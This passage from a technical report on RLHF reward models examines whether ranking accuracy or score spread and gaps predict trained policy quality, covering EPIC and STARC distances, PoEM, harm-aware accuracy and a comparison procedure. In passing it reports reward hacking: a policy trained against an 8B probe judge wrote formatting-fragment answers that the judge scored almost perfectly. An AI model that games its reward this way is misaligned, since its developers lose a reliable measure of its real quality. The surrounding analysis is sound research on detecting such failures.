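| 14 | Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork + Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 71.9 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| 15 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| 16 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 3e-6, 2 | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 3e-6, 1 | 65.6 | 58.5 | 49.2 |

Large differences in accuracy among the first nine models made almost no difference to their policies' PPO scores. Model 2 scored 18 points higher than model 9 on the benchmark, but their policies scored 60.4 and 60.2. Model 8 trained the best policy, ahead of model 1, which was 13 points more accurate. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.72 with best-of-16 scores and −0.25 with PPO scores. The PPO scores span only 1.2 points, so the negative sign probably means nothing. The policies from models 4 and 7 differ by 0.8 points even though the two models have identical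 listed settings.

Models 2 and 16, by contrast, differ by about 1 point on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differ by 3.4 points. Model 13 is the most accurate of the 17 and the best at choosing among 16 responses, yet PPO with it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points.

The first nine results also offer evidence, though only indirect, that differences in score scale were harmless. Models 4 to 9 share a starting network and preference data and differ mainly in learning rate and number of epochs. Raising either tends to widen score gaps, so the models' scales probably differ, yet their policies came out nearly equal. Malik and colleagues don't report the scales, however, and they chose the best checkpoint across several settings, which can compensate for a difference in scale and hide a run that later collapsed.

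### Shared networks and shared prompts

Malik and colleagues attribute the weak results of models 13 to 17 to two kinds of mismatch. Models 13 to 15 started from Llama 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Models 16 and 17 did start from a Tulu model but were trained only on Skywork data, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu data.

The effect of the starting network is harder to explain. Llama Instruct and Tulu come from the same base model, and the Llama-based reward models were better than all others at ranking the starting policy's own responses, at least on the best-of-16 tasks. Their rankings may have become less reliable as PPO changed what the policy wrote. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own family of models, though they don't show that this bias caused the weaker policies.

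Alternatively, the Llama-based models' scores may have been on the wrong scale for a $\beta$ of 0.05. A second set of runs with a $\beta$ of 0.0325 gave the same pattern, but reducing $\beta$ by that much is equivalent to multiplying the scores by 1.54, so these runs rule out only a small mismatch. Christian and colleagues found a larger difference in scale between two versions of one developer's reward model.

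The first nine models may also have done equally well because PPO drew its prompts from the Tulu preference data, which all nine had seen in training. Three epochs at a high learning rate could have made model 9 unreliable on the benchmark's new prompts without hurting it on the familiar ones. Its best-of-16 result, which also comes from new prompts, was the worst of the nine. The less accurate models might also make their extra errors on responses that the policy rarely writes. Shang and colleagues class such errors as benign.

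### An accurate judge with nearly constant scores

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct sign that score geometry affects the trained policy. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for answering a particular question, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. The paper's "probe" judges feed the question, the response and one criterion to a frozen language model. A small linear classifier then converts the model's internal activations into the probability that the response meets the criterion. A "generative" judge writes its verdict as text instead.

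Each run trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and changed only the judge. GPT-4o labeled the data used to train the probes and scored the final policies on 100 held-out questions. The agreement column gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses | Score of the trained policy | 95% interval |
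|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B generative | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The 8B probe agreed with GPT-4o most often but trained the weakest of the five policies. To find out why, Xie and colleagues examined the rewards at step 800, when they evaluated the policies. They looked at eight groups of four responses for each of three judges.

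| Judge | Mean reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B generative | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

They suggest that the 8B probe's rewards varied too little for GRPO to learn from. But GRPO's normalization would turn even a spread of 0.0005 into advantages of nearly full size, so the problem is more likely that differences this small are mostly noise.

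The saturation could also be a result of bad training rather than its cause. By step 800, the policy had had plenty of time to find responses that the judge overrates. The 8B probe gave almost perfect scores to a policy that scored only 0.506 with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o gave 0 to one of that policy's answers, which was full of repeated formatting fragments. That looks like ordinary reward hacking, which a ranking error can cause. Measuring the spread of scores on the starting policy's responses would help distinguish the two explanations.

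If the probe was saturated from the start, the way it was trained may be the reason. A larger language model has more features, so a linear classifier can more easily fit its training labels perfectly and push its probabilities towards 0 and 1. The probes used as rewards were trained on only 500 labelled responses, far fewer than the probes in the agreement column, so their accuracy may also have differed.

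The experiment used one seed per judge, and the intervals reflect only uncertainty from the choice of evaluation questions. The intervals for the 1.7B and 8B probes barely overlap, but another training run could shift either result.

### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

All five studies compare reward models that rank responses differently. None of them keeps the spread of rewards on the policy's own responses the same across reward models, or compares policies at equal KL divergence. The experiments that kept the ranking fixed, such as Razin and colleagues' test of a low-variance copy of a reward model and Fu and colleagues' tests of transformed scores, changed the spread or let the KL divergence vary.

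A cleaner design would keep each reward model's ranking but swap the spacing of scores between models. Suppose one reward model scores responses A, B and C at 0, 1 and 5, and another scores them at 4, 0 and 5. A researcher could keep the first model's ranking and assign the second model's scores from lowest to highest, so that A, B and C score 0, 4 and 5. Combining the second model's ranking with the first model's scores would give 1, 0 and 5.

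| Ranking taken from | Spacing taken from | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Model 1 | Model 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Model 2 | Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Model 2 | Model 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Training a policy on each row would show how much of the difference between the policies comes from the ranking and how much from the spacing. In this example, the scores in every row have a standard deviation of about 2.2 if the policy writes the three responses equally often. With real reward models, the researcher would have to rescale the scores to the same standard deviation, ideally for each prompt, so that only the relative gaps and tails differed. Mapping one model's scores onto the other's requires many sampled responses per prompt, and the mapping becomes guesswork once the policy writes responses that score above all the samples.

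Comparing policies trained with the same $\beta$ shows what happens when a developer swaps one reward model for another and leaves the other settings alone. Comparing them at equal KL divergence from the starting policy shows whether one reward model produces a better policy for the same amount of change. Training policies with each reward model at several values of $\beta$ and saving checkpoints would allow both comparisons.

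Researchers would also need to repeat the runs. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the two pairs of reward models with identical listed settings produced policies that differed by 0.8 and 1.3 points. Based on those two pairs alone, it would take about nine runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point.

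## Can such differences be detected before training?

Developers can detect many of these differences before training by comparing two reward models' scores on the same responses. Distance measures such as EPIC and STARC also give an upper limit on how badly a policy chosen with one reward can do under another. These limits are useful only if the tested responses cover those the trained policy will write, which are hard to know in advance. No measurement has yet proved reliable across studies at predicting which reward model will train the best language model.

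### Which measurements depend on the gaps

The table shows which changes to a reward model's scores can alter each measurement when the ranking stays the same. Specificity is how often equally good responses get nearly equal scores.

| Measurement | Per-prompt offset | Overall scale | Scale that varies by prompt | Relative gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | No | No | No | No |
| Harm-aware accuracy | No | No | No | Only for pairs ranked wrongly |
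| Specificity, with a fixed tolerance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward variance | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Calibration error | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Mean squared difference between two models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EPIC and STARC distances | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Variance of the score difference, divided by $2\beta^2$ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mean squared difference can be a badly misleading way to compare two reward models. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a large constant makes the difference between the two versions huge, even though both rank all policies the same way. Conversely, the difference is tiny when both rewards are tiny and one is the negative of the other, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

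### How EPIC works

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to compare two rewards without training a policy. It first removes potential-based shaping, the kind of added reward that never changes the best policy. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the adjusted reward is

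$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent draws from fixed distributions over states and actions. For a language model, we can treat a whole response as one action with nothing after it, so that $\gamma = 0$. If the comparison responses come from the same prompt, the formula reduces to $r(x,y) - \bar r(x)$, the score minus the prompt's average.

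EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of adjusted rewards, which ignores their overall scale, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if one set is a positive multiple of the other and 1 if it is a negative multiple.

Take the scores 0, 1 and 2 for responses A, B and C, and give the responses equal weight. Centring gives −1, 0 and 1. Centring 0, 1.9 and 2 gives −1.3, 0.6 and 0.7, so

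$$\rho = \frac{(-1)(-1.3) + 0 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2.54}} \approx 0.887, \qquad D \approx 0.24$$

The next table compares several sets of scores with 0, 1 and 2.

| Scores for A, B, C | Same ranking as 0, 1, 2? | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | Yes | 0.887 | 0.24 |
| 0, 0.1, 2 | Yes | 0.887 | 0.24 |
| 0, 2.1, 2 | No | 0.844 | 0.28 |

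Reversing the order of B and C has little effect on the distance here, because their scores are so close. A model that scores A, B and C at 0, 1.9 and 2 is 0.04 from one that scores them at 0, 2.1 and 2, although the two rank B and C differently. The first model is 0.46 from one that ranks all three responses the same way but scores them at 0, 0.1 and 2.

With many prompts, the result depends on whether we calculate one correlation for all the centred scores together or a separate one for each prompt. In the Pythia experiment, the low-variance copy multiplied the ground-truth reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. If scores originally varied equally on both halves, the joint correlation between the copy and the ground truth is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38, but the distance for each prompt separately is 0. The joint calculation suits RLOO, which keeps differences in scale between prompts,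 and the separate one suits GRPO, which removes them.

### What the distances guarantee

Regret is the average reward lost, as measured by one reward, when another reward determines the choice of policy. Gleave and colleagues prove that if $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are the optimal policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$J_A(\pi_A^*) - J_A(\pi_B^*) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D(R_A, R_B)$$

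where $J_A$ is a policy's expected total reward under $R_A$. The norm $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of that reward. The factor $K$ is large enough that neither optimal policy produces any outcome more than $K$ times as often as the test data does.

This guarantee covers only optimal policies, and without a KL penalty the optimal policy for both 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1.9, 2 is "always C". STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, gives a broader guarantee. It removes shaping and any change that leaves every action's expected reward the same, divides each reward by its size, and measures the distance between the results. For any two policies such that $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$, Skalse and colleagues prove that

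$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\; d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. If $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_2$ is one that training has improved according to $R_2$, this limits how much worse training can make the policy according to $R_1$.

In the three-response example, suppose one policy always writes B and another writes C 95% of the time and A otherwise. If A, B and C score 0, 1.9 and 2, both policies average 1.9. If they score 0, 1 and 2, the first policy averages 1 and the second averages 1.9. Choosing the first policy then loses 0.9 points, or 45% of the range from 0 to 2, which is the largest possible loss for these two sets of scores.

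Skalse and colleagues also prove that, for some pair of policies, the regret is at least proportional to the STARC distance, so the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. EPIC can give a positive distance to such rewards. For single responses, though, the STARC distance is exactly twice the EPIC distance when both use Euclidean norms and the same weights. In the example, the STARC distance is 0.47.

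Both distances ignore overall scale, so neither shows whether two reward models will train the same policy at the same $\beta$. In the earlier example, both distances are zero between the model with scores 0, 1, 2 and the model with scores 0, 3, 6, but at $\beta = 1$ the first model's optimal policy writes C 53% of the time and the second's writes it 93% of the time.

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Combining EPIC's adjustment with different norms cut the correlation to 0.05. These environments are far simpler than language, which has too many possible responses to list.

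### A small distance can hide a bad reward

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to make their own method fail. The task was to move a point around a wall to a goal. Mirage matched the ground-truth reward almost everywhere, but gave an even higher reward near a false goal that was hard to reach. They measured each reward's distance from the ground truth using two sources of data, then trained policies on the rewards.

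| Reward used in training | Distance on random behaviour | Distance on random and expert behaviour | Ground-truth return (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
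| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random behaviour, Mirage was closer to the ground truth than any of the learned rewards, but the policy trained on it was one of the two worst. Random behaviour rarely reached the false goal, while a policy trained on Mirage was rewarded for going there. Adding expert behaviour exposed the problem because the mixed behaviour often got past the wall and then moved away from the true goal. Expert behaviour alone would have been even worse than random behaviour at revealing the problem, giving a distance of 0.00005.

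Language models have the same problem with responses that the starting policy seldom writes. In the long-tail example from the start of the report, the starting policy writes response E once in ten thousand attempts, but the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ writes it almost every time, so $K$ is about 10,000. A test set of 1,000 sampled responses would miss E about 90% of the time, and without E the baseline and long-tailed reward models give identical scores. Even if E appears in its true proportion, the EPIC distance between them is only 0.15, less than the distance between the scores 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1.9, 2.

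Best-of-n is also vulnerable to isolated errors. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound on its regret that grows with the reward model's largest error, which can be high even when the average error is low.

### Predicting how far apart the policies will be

If we know $\beta$, we can predict the difference between two optimal policies directly from the scores. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, derive an identity that applies to the optimal policies $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ of any two reward models. With $\delta = r_2 - r_1$, the KL divergence on one prompt is

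$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1^* \,\|\, \pi_2^*) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_1^*}\big[e^{\delta(y)/\beta}\big] - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_1^*}[\delta(y)]}{\beta} \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_1^*}[\delta(y)]}{2\beta^2}$$

A constant offset cancels, but differences in scale and relative gaps remain. The exact value is at most $\Delta^2/(8\beta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the largest value of $\delta$ minus the smallest.

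If one reward model scores A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2, and the other scores them as 0, 1.9 and 2, $\delta$ is 0.9 for B and 0 for A and C. The next table uses the starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the earlier example.

| $\beta$ | Exact KL divergence | Variance approximation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.084 | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.003 | 10.1 |

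The approximation works well until $\beta$ gets small. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy for scores of 0, 1, 2 writes B less than once in 10,000 responses, so B barely affects the variance. But the optimal policy for the scores 0, 1.9, 2 writes B 36% of the time. Hamidieh and colleagues warn about this kind of failure, in which a rare response with a large score difference dominates the exact value but is missing from the test data.

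They also predict the trained policy, using existing policies trained for other rewards. Their method, PoEM, treats each existing policy's change in log-probability from the starting policy as a kind of reward. It finds the weighted sum of these changes that best matches the new reward's centred scores on a small set of responses. To generate text, it uses the same weights to sum the changes for each possible next token, then adds the result to the starting policy's log-probability for that token.

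In one test, the result of PPO on an 8-billion-parameter reward model was predicted from five policies trained on smaller reward models of the same family. The prediction matched the trained policy's reward gain and was closer to that policy than a second training run on the same reward model was.

PoEM also estimates when its predictions are reliable by checking how well the weighted sum fits held-out scores. The researchers counted a prediction as a failure if it achieved less than half of the gain from training and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was. Among rewards with a good fit, 3 of 23 predictions failed, compared with 15 of 27 among the rest.

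The method needs a collection of policies trained from the same starting point, and it can miss reward hacking if the responses used for fitting include no examples of it. The language experiments used only small models.

### Harm-aware accuracy

A different approach is to keep pairwise labels but stop counting mistakes that are unlikely to affect training. Shang and colleagues do this with harm-aware accuracy. Let $y^+$ be the preferred response, $y_1^-, \dots, y_K^-$ the rejected ones, and $\bar V(x)$ the starting policy's average score on the prompt, estimated from samples. Over a set $\mathcal S$ of labelled examples,

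$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{\mathcal S} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\, \bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

An incorrect ranking therefore counts as correct if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, because training generally makes such responses less likely.

The average depends on the gaps between scores, so two reward models with the same ranking can differ in harm-aware accuracy. Suppose people prefer A to B, and the starting policy again writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One reward model scores the three responses 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 0.1 and 2, so both wrongly rank B above A. The first model's average score is 0.7 and B scores above it, so the error counts. The second model's average is 0.43 and B scores below it, so the error doesn't count. However, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly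 always has a harm-aware accuracy of 100%, so this measure couldn't detect the problem with the low-variance copy.

Shang and colleagues used RLOO to train four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. They used ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted gains better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually came closer to the best possible gain. But the Spearman correlations with ground-truth gain stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

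They also tried giving more weight to pairs that the starting policy was likely to write, but this didn't consistently help. That is a little surprising, since under their theory errors on unlikely responses are benign.

### When accuracy did predict the outcome

The best evidence for accuracy as a predictor comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations. The researchers trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. After 12,190 votes, they checked which measurements of the reward models had best predicted the results.

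Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor, with an overall correlation of 0.77. Judging each reward model mainly by the kinds of prompt on which it was least accurate raised the correlation to 0.80. Separability, which measures how confidently a reward model's choices distinguish one language model from another, was less useful. Rank correlation had almost no predictive value, but it measured how well each reward model ranked 20 language models overall rather than responses to a given prompt.

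This experiment couldn't have detected an effect of gap size. For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting model wrote 16 responses, and the reward model scored them. Frick and colleagues used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the response at a randomly chosen rank as the rejected one, with the same random ranks for every reward model. They then trained on these pairs with DPO, without the scores. Two reward models with the same ranking would have produced identical training data, however different their gaps. The result supports accuracy as a predictor when only the order matters, although with nine reward models the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

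Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy on individual users' preferences predicts results when training uses the scores. They compared six reward models, using a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the final result was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older benchmarks of personal preferences predicted results less well, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.14.

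Ma and colleagues offer only weak evidence that their benchmark correlates strongly with later performance. Their confidence intervals show that about 1,000 pairs per subject area are enough to measure each model's accuracy, but not that six models are enough to establish a correlation. The judge also scored the policies using the same kind of user-specific criteria that determined the benchmark's labels, which may favour this benchmark over the others.

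Reward models can also differ in the quality of their reasoning, not just in the gaps between their scores. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning and a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts only weakly predicted how well the trained policies performed, while a score that also assessed the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with performance on one benchmark. Two such models can give equally accurate verdicts even though one model's reasoning is much less reliable on new responses.

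### A procedure for comparing two reward models

A developer choosing between two reward models can combine these measurements with a few training runs:

1. **Score the policy's own responses.** Sample at least 16 responses to each of several hundred training prompts, and score them all with both models. Then add each model's favourite out of 32 fresh samples per prompt. Frick and colleagues note that choosing among 32 responses moves the output about as far from the starting policy, in KL divergence, as PPO typically does. If policies from earlier projects are available, include their responses too, especially any known cases of reward hacking.

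2. **Compare the rankings.** Count how often the models disagree about which of two responses is better, and have people check some of the disagreements. Pay most attention to the responses near the top, since training will make those more common.

3. **Compare the spread and gaps for each prompt.** Using only the ordinary samples, divide one model's standard deviation by the other's on each prompt. If the ratio is about the same everywhere, the spreads differ only in overall scale. If it varies, the models will divide the training effort differently between prompts unless the algorithm normalizes each group. Then plot one model's centred scores against the other's. A curve means that the relative gaps differ, and a few isolated points at the top may indicate a long tail.

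4. **Match the scale.** Divide each model's scores by the square root of its average variance within prompts. The variance of the difference between their centred scores is then $2(1-\rho) = 4D^2$, so the predicted KL divergence between the optimal policies is about $2D^2/\beta^2$. For an EPIC distance of 0.05 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, that is 0.5. This is only a rough guide, because it uses the starting policy's responses and can fail badly when $\beta$ is small.

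5. **Train at several values of $\beta$.** For example, use 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 for each model, with the same prompts and learning rate. Save checkpoints throughout, and repeat the runs with different random seeds.

6. **Compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy.** Use human evaluators, or a judge that didn't learn from the same preference data as either reward model. If one policy is better at equal $\beta$ but not at equal KL, the likely cause is scale, and adjusting $\beta$ should fix it. If it is still better at equal KL by more than the variation between seeds, the cause is more likely to be the ranking, the relative gaps or the tails. Training again on a version with one model's ranking and the other's spacing can help separate these causes.
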